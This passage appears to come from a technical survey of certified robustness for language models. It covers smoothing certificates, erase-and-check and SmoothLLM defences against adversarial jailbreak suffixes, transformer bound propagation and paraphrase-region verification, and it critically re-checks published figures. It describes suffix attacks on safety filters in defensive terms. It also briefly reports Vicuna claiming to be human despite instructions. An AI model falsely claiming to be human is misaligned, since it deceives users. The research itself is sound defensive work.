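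Wang and colleagues hide words in this way, fill the gaps with synonyms and discard copies whose meaning has drifted. With ChatGPT-3.5, they report average radii of 1.58 words on film-review sentences, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. These radii apply to a shortened text, which a language model produces by keeping the most important words of the original. One change to the original could alter which words the model keeps. Wang and colleagues also multiply the permitted loss by a factor γ of at most 1, defined as the worst-case chance that the answer changes when a changed word is visible. This chance can't be measured for untried attacks, so they use the model's score on the original text instead, assuming that two events are approximately independent.

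The proof also wrongly assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the mask covers every word on which they differ. Choosing a synonym for a masked word requires knowing that word, so changing the word would change its replacement. The radii are better understood as estimates than as certificates.

Cheng and colleagues' method, stratified ablation, hides only tokens in the user's message. A chatbot wraps each message in a fixed template that the user can't edit, so there is no need to hide any of the template, and hiding it would make the model perform worse. The method hides tokens by blocking the model's access to them, which leaves the remaining tokens in their original positions.

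Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens with 70% of the message visible, far above the other results, but their proof does not support it. In the proof they derive the condition above, a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ), but in the theorem they state it as 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1. With 70% of the tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single change, so the proof's condition requires a lead of 1.4. A lead can't exceed 1, so the method certifies no changes. Even the mistaken condition would allow a radius of at most 7 with the 100,000 samples they drew. With 10% of tokens visible, they report a median radius of 28, but the correct limit is 6, as in the masking example.

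### Insertions and deletions without sampling

Bound propagation works when each word can be replaced only from a fixed list, but it fails when any edits up to a set number are allowed. Its ranges are defined for a text of fixed length, so they can't cover insertions or deletions. Replacements are also a problem because even a single one can put any character at any position, and the smallest ranges that cover all the resulting texts also cover every other text of the same length.

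*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead uses a limit on the network's sensitivity. Suppose one character edit can change the lead of one label over another by at most G. If G is 1 and a text's top label leads by 2.5, the text keeps that label through two edits, because they can reduce the lead by at most 2. In general, dividing the top label's lead over each competing label by G and rounding down gives one value per competitor, and the certified radius is the smallest of these.

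For convolutional classifiers, G is the product of one limit per layer. Inserting or deleting a character changes the sequence of embeddings by the norm of that character's embedding vector, and replacing a character changes it by the distance between the two characters' vectors. The largest of these values over the whole alphabet is the limit for the embedding layer. Each later layer can multiply a difference by at most a factor that depends on the size of its weights. Since insertions and deletions change the length of the sequence, the method measures the difference at each layer with a distance for sequences of vectors that reduces to the Levenshtein distance on characters.

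The certificate is deterministic and takes a single run of the network, which makes it at least four orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, it certified the correct label for 38.80% of texts under one edit and 13.93% under two. Both the radii and the networks are small. G is pessimistic because multiplying the worst cases of all layers assumes that they can occur together. The method does not yet extend to transformers.

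### Erasing instead of masking

Kumar and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees for suffixes with a procedure called erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter that labels text as safe or harmful. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

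Suppose the filter flags a prompt P, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the erased versions is exactly P, so the procedure must label the longer prompt harmful, whatever the suffix contains. If the filter is deterministic, the argument requires no noise or confidence interval. The certified accuracy is easy to calculate because it equals the filter's accuracy on unattacked harmful prompts. For every value of d, it was 92% on AdvBench with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task.

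However, the number of filter runs grows with d and with the attacker's freedom. The table gives this number for a received prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of which may have been added.

| Where the added tokens may be | Growth in filter runs | Runs for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n × d | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | n^d | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

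Only the first two rows are practical at this budget. Kumar and colleagues also propose faster versions that check only some of the erased texts, but these lose the guarantee.

Erase-and-check can also reject harmless prompts. "How do I build a bomb shelter" is harmless, but erasing the last word makes it harmful. If the filter correctly flags the shorter question, erase-and-check rejects the longer one. This seems to be uncommon in practice. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT, whose training data included cut-off versions of safe prompts. These rates are test results and are not guaranteed, because the certificate covers only harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no motive to make their own safe prompts look harmful.

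Erase-and-check flags a prompt if any altered copy looks harmful, and a smoothed detector with a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ comes close to the same rule. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* shows that as the noise approaches its maximum, the certificate of a smoothed detector with a fixed prefix approaches this kind of all-or-nothing result, with a radius of either zero or infinity. The paper also warns that an infinite radius can mislead, because a few appended words may change what the user is asking. Both methods certify the detector's label but not the chatbot's answer.

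### When the certificate assumes something about the attack

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to the chatbot's responses. The defence makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the defence returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

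Their certificate gives the probability that the returned answer is harmless. Unlike the masking certificate, it assumes that the attack suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. They describe this as a simplifying assumption and support it with tests in which changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut the success rate of some attacks to below 1%.

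If a prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 of which are the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy, an average of 10 changes fall within the suffix. With k = 8, at least k changes fall there in 86% of copies. Given the assumption, the chance that at least half of the answers from ten copies are harmless is 99.9%.

The input region contains only k-unstable suffixes, but the attacker chooses the suffix, and a defender can't tell from a prompt's text whether it belongs to the region. A suffix written in persuasive plain English may still work after a few typing errors, in which case the 99.9% does not apply.

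Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with seven billion parameters. As they changed more characters of the suffix, the attack's success rate fell gradually but did not reach zero. Curves fitted to two sets of tests on Llama 2 levelled off at 1.3% and 4.3%. The paper therefore assumes only that the suffix is (k, ε)-unstable, meaning that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Setting ε to zero gives the original guarantee.

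The share of harmless copies is then at least (1 − ε) × 86%, down from 86%. With ε = 0.05 this is 82%, and the guarantee for ten copies falls only slightly, to 99.6%. With ε = 0.5, the guarantee falls to 45%. The guarantee depends heavily on ε, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate from two known types of attack. They acknowledge that their fitted values may not carry over to other attacks or models.

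The estimate also averages over many prompts, while the definition concerns a single suffix. An average success rate of 5% could mean that one suffix in twenty survives every change. Using ten copies instead of one gives no extra protection against such a suffix, and an attacker who can try many suffixes needs to find only one.

Standard smoothing can certify the same kind of character noise without any assumption about the attack, but the result is much more modest. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* reports an average radius of 3.84 characters on the GPT-4o detector, at the same threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

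## Certifying over balls around the embeddings

Unlike word lists and edit budgets, which define a region as a set of texts, a norm ball lets each embedding of a text move by a distance of at most ε in any direction. Verifiers of image classifiers already use norm balls, so their algorithms carry over with few changes. Norm balls also don't require deciding whether words such as "film" and "movie" mean the same thing.

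A ball also covers an attack that the other regions don't cover. Anyone with the published weights of an open-weight model can skip the tokeniser and feed vectors straight into the first layer. A small ball usually contains only one real text, but that doesn't matter here because the attacker's vectors don't have to correspond to text. However, the attacker has no reason to keep the vectors close to the original embeddings, and the published certificates cover only tiny distances.

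### The region and its radius

The first verifier for transformers came from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. Their region lets a chosen set P of tokens move and holds the others still:

S = { x′ : ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε for i in P, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all other i }.

The subscript p sets how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any coordinate, the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. If all 256 coordinates of an embedding change by 0.01, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.01, the ℓ2 distance is 0.16 and the ℓ1 distance is 2.56, so radii in different norms are not comparable.

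For a classifier with two labels, the output property is that the correct label scores higher than the other everywhere in S. The verifier computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead over all of S, and a positive bound proves the property. Repeating this for different values of ε gives the certified radius, the largest ε for which the proof succeeds.

### Inside a transformer block

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block contains several attention heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three fixed weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head then scores how relevant token j is to token i:

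sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the number of coordinates in a query. Softmax turns the scores for token i into weights, and the head outputs the average of all the values under those weights. The block adds this output to the token's vector and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. It also applies layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

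Earlier verifiers could handle feed-forward networks of this kind. Attention is different because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies the input by fixed weights. It also makes each token's output depend on every other token.

### Linear bounds

Bound propagation with plain ranges fails quickly here. Even in the small network from the first section, with inputs free to move by 0.2, it could not prove that the first output exceeds the second, because the ranges don't record that both outputs depend on the same inputs.

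Shi and colleagues bound each quantity by two linear functions of earlier quantities instead of two numbers. In that network the first output is 2x₁ − x₂ throughout the region. The second is the ReLU of z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and since z₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, the ReLU is never above the line 0.75z₂ + 0.15. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a lead of at least

1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.15.

This is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, where it equals 0.2, so the property holds.

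For a transformer, the verifier starts from the lead at the output and substitutes the linear bounds of one layer after another until only the embeddings remain. If the final lower bound has coefficients wᵢ for token i, then moving the tokens in P can reduce it by at most

ε × (sum over i in P of ‖wᵢ‖_q),

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ∞ ball, ‖wᵢ‖_q is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Substituting backwards through attention is expensive because each position brings in all the others. At the attention layers, Shi and colleagues therefore compute bounds forwards, directly in terms of the moving embeddings, which cuts the cost of the backward pass by a factor proportional to the length of the text.

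### The product of queries and keys

Suppose a query coordinate is q = 2 + t and a key coordinate is k = 3 − t, where t is an input between −1 and 1. Their product is 6 + t − t², which lies between 4 and 6.25. The methods differ in how much of this dependence on t they retain.

Ranges give q between 1 and 3 and k between 2 and 4, so the product could be anything from 2 to 12.

Shi and colleagues use the fact that q − 1 and k − 2 are never negative, so (q − 1)(k − 2) ≥ 0, which rearranges to qk ≥ 2q + k − 2. In terms of t, the right-hand side is 5 + t, which is at least 4. In the same way, (q − 1)(4 − k) ≥ 0 gives qk ≤ 4q + k − 4 = 7 + 3t, which is at most 10.

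A second upper bound, 2q + 3k − 6 = 7 − t, is equally good on average, but its maximum here is only 8. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe that any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, and they use gradient descent to choose the weights that best help prove the desired property. One quarter of the first bound plus three quarters of the second is 7 for every t, so the upper bound falls to 7.

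Zonotopes keep the shared factor t explicitly. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1, so 2 + t and 3 − t are one-dimensional zonotopes. Adding zonotopes or multiplying them by fixed weights gives another zonotope with no approximation, but multiplying 2 + t by 3 − t produces a t² term, which an ordinary zonotope cannot represent. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) adapted zonotopes to transformers with a version suited to several norms. According to Huang and colleagues, this method is considerably more efficient than backward linear bounds but does not prove more.

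*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses constrained polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of factors and equations between factors. They store 6 + t − t² exactly, and bounding each term separately then gives a range of 4 to 7. In one dimension this is no tighter than the best linear bound, but a score adds up many such products, and keeping the polynomials lets terms from different products cancel before anything is bounded. Multiplying an expression with h₁ terms by one with h₂ terms gives h₁ × h₂ terms, so the verifier has to merge the smaller ones into an error term.

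In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that some looseness is unavoidable. Computing the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens moving in boxes, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known and probably none exists. The exact worst case can be computed efficiently if the query's token is held fixed or if every token comes from an explicit list of alternatives. The list case remains efficient even though the number of possible texts is the product of the list lengths.

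For the hard case, Ataei replaces each product of two unknowns, such as an attention weight times a token's movement, with a new unknown, and arranges these in a matrix. Any matrix of actual products must be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that standard solvers can handle. Maximising the head's output over all matrices that meet this condition gives a sound bound on it.

### Softmax and layer normalization

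A common way to bound softmax is to split it into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a multiplication, and bound each step separately. This loses the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Suppose a head's three attention weights have ranges of 0.40 to 0.60, 0.20 to 0.42 and 0.05 to 0.10, and the verifier must prove that the first token always gets the most weight. Taken separately, the ranges allow 0.40 for the first token and 0.42 for the second. But if the second weight is 0.42 and the third is at most 0.10, the first must be at least 0.48. Constrained polynomial zonotopes can represent the constraint on the sum, which lets the verifier use this argument.

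Ataei represents the lower side of the exponential exactly and puts a chord above it. The resulting error shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter.

Papers differ on how much of the difficulty they attribute to softmax. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) lists it as a source of difficulty alongside the two matrix products in attention. In Ataei's hardness proof, the difficulty comes from the query–key product alone. The two claims are compatible, since softmax can be easy to bound tightly and still cause most of the error in a verifier that bounds it loosely.

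Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation, so the bounds on its output become extremely wide when the lower bound on the variance is close to zero. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports interval bounds about 10¹⁵ wide after the first layer of BERT-tiny, the two-layer model from the first section. To limit the width, the paper uses the fact that the d normalized coordinates have mean 0 and squares that sum to d, so none can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value before the learned rescaling. For GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768 and the limit is 27.7, however loose the earlier bounds are.

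Bounding one operation at a time makes the bounds much looser here, even when the variance stays well away from zero. If a 768-coordinate vector moves by a Euclidean distance of at most ρ, the squares of the changes can add at most ρ²/768 to the variance. A verifier that bounds each coordinate's square separately has to allow nearly the whole movement ρ in every coordinate at once, and Ataei calculates that the result is 767 times too large. Adjusting the slopes of the linear bounds cannot remove this looseness.

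### Results

The table covers properties of a model's output, except for the last row, which bounds the output of one attention head. "Attack" is the share of texts for which random sampling and a gradient-based search found no violation. No sound method could certify a larger share.

| Method | Model | Region | Certified | Attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds of Shi and colleagues | 3 attention layers, Yelp reviews | one token, ℓ2 | average radius 0.130 | – | up to 21 s per radius |
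| Blended linear bounds of Huang and colleagues | same | one token, ℓ2 | average radius 0.142 | – | up to 100 s per radius |
| Optimised linear bounds (α-CROWN) | BERT-tiny with a substitute activation function | all tokens, ℓ∞, 0.002 | 80% of 10 texts | – | 12 s |
| Constrained polynomial zonotopes | BERT-tiny, 4.4 million parameters | all tokens, ℓ∞, 0.002 | 95% of 100 texts | 98% | 0.7 s |
| Constrained polynomial zonotopes | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | all tokens, ℓ∞, 0.001 | 92% of 50 texts | 96% | 22 s |
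| Constrained polynomial zonotopes | GPT-2 small | all tokens, ℓ∞, 0.002 | 40% of 50 texts | 90% | 22 s |
| Conic bound of Ataei | one head of GPT-2 small | all tokens, ℓ2, 0.1% of each token's length | median gap 0.9% of the output's range | – | 22 s for 5 tokens |

Huang and colleagues tested classifiers with one to three attention layers on Yelp reviews and film-review sentences. Their blended bounds raised the average ℓ2 radius by 0.5% to 9% over the bounds of Shi and colleagues. The certified radius was larger in more than 85% of cases, which is a weaker result than they claim in their introduction, where they say they verify 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. Finding the largest radius takes about 15 runs, so one token position in one sentence can take 25 minutes on the three-layer model.

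For BERT-tiny, the property is that the predicted label stays the same, whether or not it is correct. The α-CROWN figure is not a fair comparison because the tool could not process the model's activation function. The researchers replaced that function, which produced a different and less accurate model.

The property for GPT-2 small is that the most probable next token remains the most probable of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also reports 90% at radius 0.002, but that figure comes from comparing the top token with only 19 other tokens. The remaining 50,237 could in principle overtake it, and a cruder bound that covers them lowers the figure to 40%.

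For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the paper certifies that the token receiving a head's largest attention weight stays the same throughout the box. It does not certify any property of the output, such as the next word. The next table gives the share of head-and-position pairs for which each method proved the attention property, on texts of eight tokens.

| Model and layer | Radius (ℓ∞) | Polynomial zonotopes | Linear bounds | Intervals | Attack | Time per text |
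|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 4.2% | 21.9% | 62.5% | not reported |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

The samples are small, with five texts for each of the first two rows, one for the third and three for GPT-2 medium. The 22-second figure for the second layer is also doubtful, because an appendix to the same paper gives about 130 seconds for one stage of the calculation and 90 for another.

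Linear bounds do worse than intervals on these models, although they usually do better. An attention score in GPT-2 is the sum of 64 products. Linear bounds relax each product separately, while the interval baseline first combines the weight matrices, so that positive and negative terms cancel.

First-layer certificates can help in studying how a model works. Earlier research had classified two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small as doing the same job, detecting a repeated name. Over 60 prompts and a radius of 0.0005, one head provably kept its target on every prompt and the other on only one. The second head was already less reliable on the unaltered prompts, attending to the expected token on only 36 of them.

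Ataei bounds the output of one attention head in GPT-2 small, along a single direction, when all the normalized vectors the head reads can move. When each vector can move by 0.1% of its length, the proven bound exceeds the worst case found by search by a median of 0.9% of the total distance the output can move. This gap grows to 13.5% at 1% of the length and 21.2% at 2%. The bound was tighter than linear bounds on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The result doesn't cover what the rest of the network does with the head's output.

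### The estimated part of the multi-layer results

Passing polynomial zonotopes through one block after another fails within a few layers. In a four-layer test model, at a radius of 0.005, the share of attention targets that could be proven fell to 12.5% in the third layer and 0% in the fourth, although attacks failed to change 95% and 80% of the targets in those layers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore treats all the layers below the one of interest as a single function and replaces it by its tangent at the original input. The tangent is a matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in each output per unit change in each input. For GPT-2 small, the method keeps the 128 most important of 6,144 columns and adds an error term that covers the rest, along with the function's departure from its tangent. For output i, that departure is at most

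ε × max over z in the box of ‖∇fᵢ(z) − ∇fᵢ(x₀)‖₁,

where ∇fᵢ is the vector of derivatives of output i.

The researchers cannot compute this maximum tightly, so they estimate it by taking the largest value at 30 sampled points, adding an allowance for variation between the points, and multiplying by a safety factor. For competing tokens outside the top 20 in the next-token test, they estimate how far the model's last vector moves from 20 samples and multiply that by a safety factor. All the results above the first layer depend on such estimates.

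A safety factor of 1.5 was too small, since a gradient-based attack on GPT-2 small broke two next-token certificates. Raising the factor to 2 removed both violations but cut the certified rate at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no violations in 450 tests on BERT-tiny and GPT-2 small, but those tests include the ones that led them to choose the factor. These results are neither proofs nor statistical bounds with a stated confidence, so they do not meet the definition of a certificate.

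The paper argues that the method remains sound in principle because a proven bound on the error exists. On the four-layer model, that bound is useless in practice. For the input to the fourth layer at radius 0.005, the bound is 124.68, while the estimate is 0.061. The paper also describes the estimate as conservative because it is much smaller than the proven bound, but a safe estimate has to exceed the true error, and being far below a loose upper limit doesn't show that.

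Some of the paper's figures conflict with its claim that no certificate failed. In the fourth layer of the test model, at radius 0.005, the method certified 34 of 40 attention targets, but attacks left only 32 unchanged, so at least two certificates must be wrong. The conflict is larger in the first layer of GPT-2 small for a second property, that the token a head attends to most still receives at least a fifth of the head's attention. At radius 0.005, the method certified this property in 85.4% of cases, but attacks left it intact in only 44.8%. Either the two figures measure different things or many of those certificates are false. For the attention targets in the table above, the certified share is always below the share that attacks left unchanged.

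### What depth costs and what length costs

The bounds get looser with depth, because the error from each block enters the products in the next. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues on Yelp, the average ℓ2 radius certified by the older linear bounds fell from 0.307 with one attention layer to 0.211 with two and 0.130 with three. The deeper models could also be more fragile, which the experiments can't rule out because they include no attacks. The GPT-2 figures separate the two effects better, with the gap between the attack figure and the certified share growing from 2.5 percentage points at the first layer to 30.2 at the second and 35.4 at the third.

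Most of the jump between the first and second layers comes from dropping columns of the derivative matrix. The number of columns is the number of tokens times the width of the model, so longer texts and wider models both make the jump larger. BERT-tiny keeps 64 of 1,024 columns, and its gap in the second layer is only 2.5 points at radius 0.002. GPT-2 small keeps about 2% of its columns for eight tokens, and keeping the same number of columns for 80 tokens would retain only 0.2%.

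Longer inputs also weaken the proof directly when more tokens can move. The linear method subtracts one term from the guaranteed lead for each moving token. Huang and colleagues therefore moved one or two tokens at a time, explaining that the certified radius becomes too small to compare methods when more than three move. Even a single moving token affects every position from the second attention layer onwards.

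Longer text does not make the softmax itself harder to bound. For a simpler certificate, Ataei proves error limits that do not depend explicitly on the number of tokens. Once the ranges of the scores are known, this certificate handles a million scores in 1.4 seconds. Its limits are much looser, however, with a median gap of 20.5% at the smallest radius, compared with 0.9% for the more complex certificate.

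The tighter conic bound takes much longer to compute as the input grows. Its median solve time was 22 seconds when a head read 5 tokens, 115 seconds for 9 and 382 seconds for 13. The matrix of products has 193 rows per token, so a prompt of 100 tokens would need a matrix with 19,300 rows and about 370 million entries for one head at one position, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

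## Certifying over regions built from paraphrases

The certified balls of the previous section almost never contain another sentence. Regions defined by word lists or small edit budgets contain other real texts, but these keep most of the original's wording. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) object that researchers took this notion of robustness from work on images, and that it covers only "a narrow spectrum of linguistic phenomena".

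Their example is the review "the movie was good". A classifier that withstands word substitutions also gets "the film was nice" right, but it may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion in entirely different words. Such cases are common, because rare words and constructions together make up a large part of ordinary language. They also point out that a misclassified vector that no text produces can make a proof fail, as with the boxes around word lists. And because many embeddings place "good" close to "bad", a region of nearby words can include some that reverse the correct label.

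La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose a different standard, semantic robustness, which uses a linguistic rule, such as negating a sentence, to generate new texts. The rule may change the correct label, so a model should classify "the movie was not good" as negative. A model with accuracy p on the task is semantically robust to the rule if its expected accuracy on the generated texts is at least p − τ, for some small τ. With p = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, a model can misclassify 15% of the new texts on average and still qualify. This is a standard for testing, and meeting it does not certify the model.

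A second group still required the right label at every point of the region but changed how the region is drawn. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, call a proof over a ball in embedding space "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". If the ball around a sentence contains no other sentence, proving that the classifier is right throughout the ball gives a user no more assurance than running the classifier on that one sentence. They suggest drawing the region around several rewordings of the sentence, in the hope that it will also contain new rewordings.

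### From a sentence to a box

Casadio and colleagues developed this idea on two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The other has 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 are medical. A chatbot might need to recognise the medical ones to avoid giving medical advice. For both datasets, the output property is that the classifier recognises the question at every point in the region.

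The method first generates rewordings. Simple rules change characters ("Are yovu a robot?") or words ("Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?"), and language models rewrite whole sentences, turning "How long will I be contagious?" into "Will I be contagious for long?". An encoder called Sentence-BERT then turns each sentence into a single vector, which the method reduces to 30 coordinates. Because every vector has the same length, the method can handle rewordings with different numbers of words, which were a problem for the synonym methods.

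The region is the smallest box containing the vectors of a sentence and its rewordings, which Casadio and colleagues compute in the same way as Jia and colleagues did for word lists. Such a box fits badly if the vectors lie along a diagonal. For example, the smallest box around the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2.2) and (3, 2.8) is 2 wide and 1.8 high, with an area of 3.6. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a box of about 2.69 by 0.28, with an area of 0.76. Casadio and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the directions in which the data vary most, and rotate the data to align these directions with the axes before drawing the boxes.

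The convex hull, which contains exactly the weighted averages of the vectors, would be tighter still. Casadio and colleagues rule it out because the computation it requires grows like p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, which for seven points in 30 dimensions is 7¹⁵, or about five trillion. But that is the computation needed to find the hull's boundary. A verifier could instead treat the seven averaging weights as the inputs and require them to sum to 1, much as Huang and colleagues did with their simplex.

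The hull would have a worse problem, because seven points span at most six dimensions. In a 30-dimensional space their hull has no volume, so a new sentence would almost never fall in it. The box has volume and about a billion corners, and almost all of it lies outside the hull. This extra space makes the box harder to verify but also lets it contain new sentences.

### Training and verifying the classifier

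The classifier that reads these vectors has 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU units and two outputs, one for each label. It has 4,226 parameters.

Casadio and colleagues train the classifier with a version of projected gradient descent, a common method of adversarial training. The method starts from a sentence's vector and moves each coordinate a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Any coordinate that leaves the paraphrase box is moved back to the nearest face. After several rounds, the method adds the resulting point to the training data with the correct label. Unlike the usual method, theirs varies the step size with the width of the box in each coordinate, since a paraphrase box can be wide in one direction and very narrow in another.

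The main verifier is Marabou, which is complete. It gets exact answers on ReLU networks by splitting the problem into cases. The two-output network from the first section has two cases when its inputs can move by 0.2. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second output is x₁ − x₂ and the first output exceeds it by x₁, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second output is zero and the first exceeds it by 2x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.2. Both cases are linear, and the property holds in both. A network with 128 ReLUs has up to 2¹²⁸ cases, so Marabou first computes bounds on each unit, which show that many ReLUs need no split.

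For comparison, Casadio and colleagues also use ERAN, an incomplete verifier that encloses the possible values at each layer in simple shapes.

### Which part the proof covers

The system computes N(E(s)), where s is a sentence, E is the encoder and N is the small classifier. Only N is verified. The encoder has 22 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the classifier, and full verification of transformers is far more limited (see the previous section). *ANTONIO* put the limit of the best verifier in 2023 at a few hundred thousand nodes.

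The certificate therefore guarantees that if the encoder places a sentence inside the box, the classifier recognises it. No one can list the sentences inside the box, because the encoder can't be run backwards. An operator can run the encoder to check whether a single sentence falls inside the box, but running the tiny classifier on the result takes almost no extra computation and gives the answer directly. The proof is useful only with separate evidence about which sentences the encoder places in the box.

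It also doesn't cover the chatbot's reply. The classifier is a filter that recognises sensitive questions, and another part of the system must then act on them. To justify using a filter, Casadio and colleagues tested the alternative of putting an instruction in the chatbot's prompt. They told Vicuna-13b, an open model from 2023, to give a fixed reply whenever someone asked about its nature. It did so for 58% of the questions that called for the fixed reply, and about half of the fixed replies it gave were to other questions. It claimed to be human at least five times. The trained classifier was right on about 93% of test sentences.

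### The trade-off between verifiability and generalisability

Casadio and colleagues measure a set of regions in two ways. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier proves the property. Generalisability is the share of test sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region.

The test sentences are new rewordings of the training sentences, 144,500 for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones. The table gives results for a classifier with ordinary training. Each cube is an ℓ∞ ball around one sentence, and the single large box covers all the recognised questions.

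| Questions | Region | Average volume | Verifiability, ERAN | Verifiability, Marabou | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | one large box | 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% | – | 50.9% |
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Robot | boxes around word changes | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.7% | – | 2.0% |
| Medical | one large box | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | – | 37.1% |
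| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical | boxes around rewritten sentences | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.9% | – | 0.1% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify, but only ten of the 11,209 medical rewordings fell inside any of them. This trade-off is partly a matter of logic. Enlarging a region can add sentences but cannot make it easier to verify, because any proof for the larger region also covers the smaller one. Changing a region's shape could make it both contain more sentences and be easier to verify, which is the hope behind paraphrase regions.

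The large box scores 0% because of how Casadio and colleagues build it. They shrink it to exclude every training sentence with the other label. For each such sentence, they move one face of the box just past it, choosing the face that loses the fewest sentences with the wanted label. The last sentence they exclude ends up just outside the box. If the classifier labels that sentence correctly, it gives the same label to the nearest point inside the box, which is a counterexample. A more powerful verifier could therefore help only if the classifier got that sentence wrong.

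Casadio and colleagues describe the verified boxes as containing up to 47.67% of the new sentences, but their generalisability figures count sentences in every region, including regions where the proof failed. With ordinary training, Marabou verified only 11.7% of the boxes, and the best training raised this to 45.1%. If the sentences were spread evenly over the boxes, proofs would cover about 21% of them with the best training. The same calculation gives 7% for the larger cubes and 2% for the smallest ones. The true figure for the paraphrase boxes is probably lower, since large boxes tend to contain more sentences and are harder to verify, but the comparison still favours paraphrase boxes.

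The test sentences also resemble the ones used to build the boxes. For the robot questions, the rewordings in this experiment were all typing errors or rule-based word changes, not full paraphrases, and they came from the same training questions. The experiment shows that a box built from word changes contains other small changes to the same question. It gives no evidence that a box around "Are you a robot?" contains "Am I speaking with a person?", the kind of variation that motivated the method.

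### Shape or volume

Paraphrase boxes could do better than tiny cubes only because they are a better size, so Casadio and colleagues compared them with cubes of similar volume (ε = 0.05). Marabou verified 11.7% of the word-change boxes for the robot questions and 1.8% of the cubes. For the medical questions, it verified 61.6% of the boxes around rewritten sentences and 38.0% of the cubes, although the boxes had 200 times the cubes' average volume. Casadio and colleagues concluded that the gain comes partly from size and partly from shape.

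This control is weaker than it looks, because halving every side of a 30-dimensional box makes its volume about a billion times smaller. A few large boxes can therefore dominate the average volume while most are much smaller than the cubes, and so easier to verify. Matching the median volume would have been better. Small boxes can't be the whole explanation, though, since the paraphrase boxes contained at least as many test sentences as the cubes did. The difference was clear for the robot questions but only 28 sentences out of 11,209 for the medical ones.

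### What training adds

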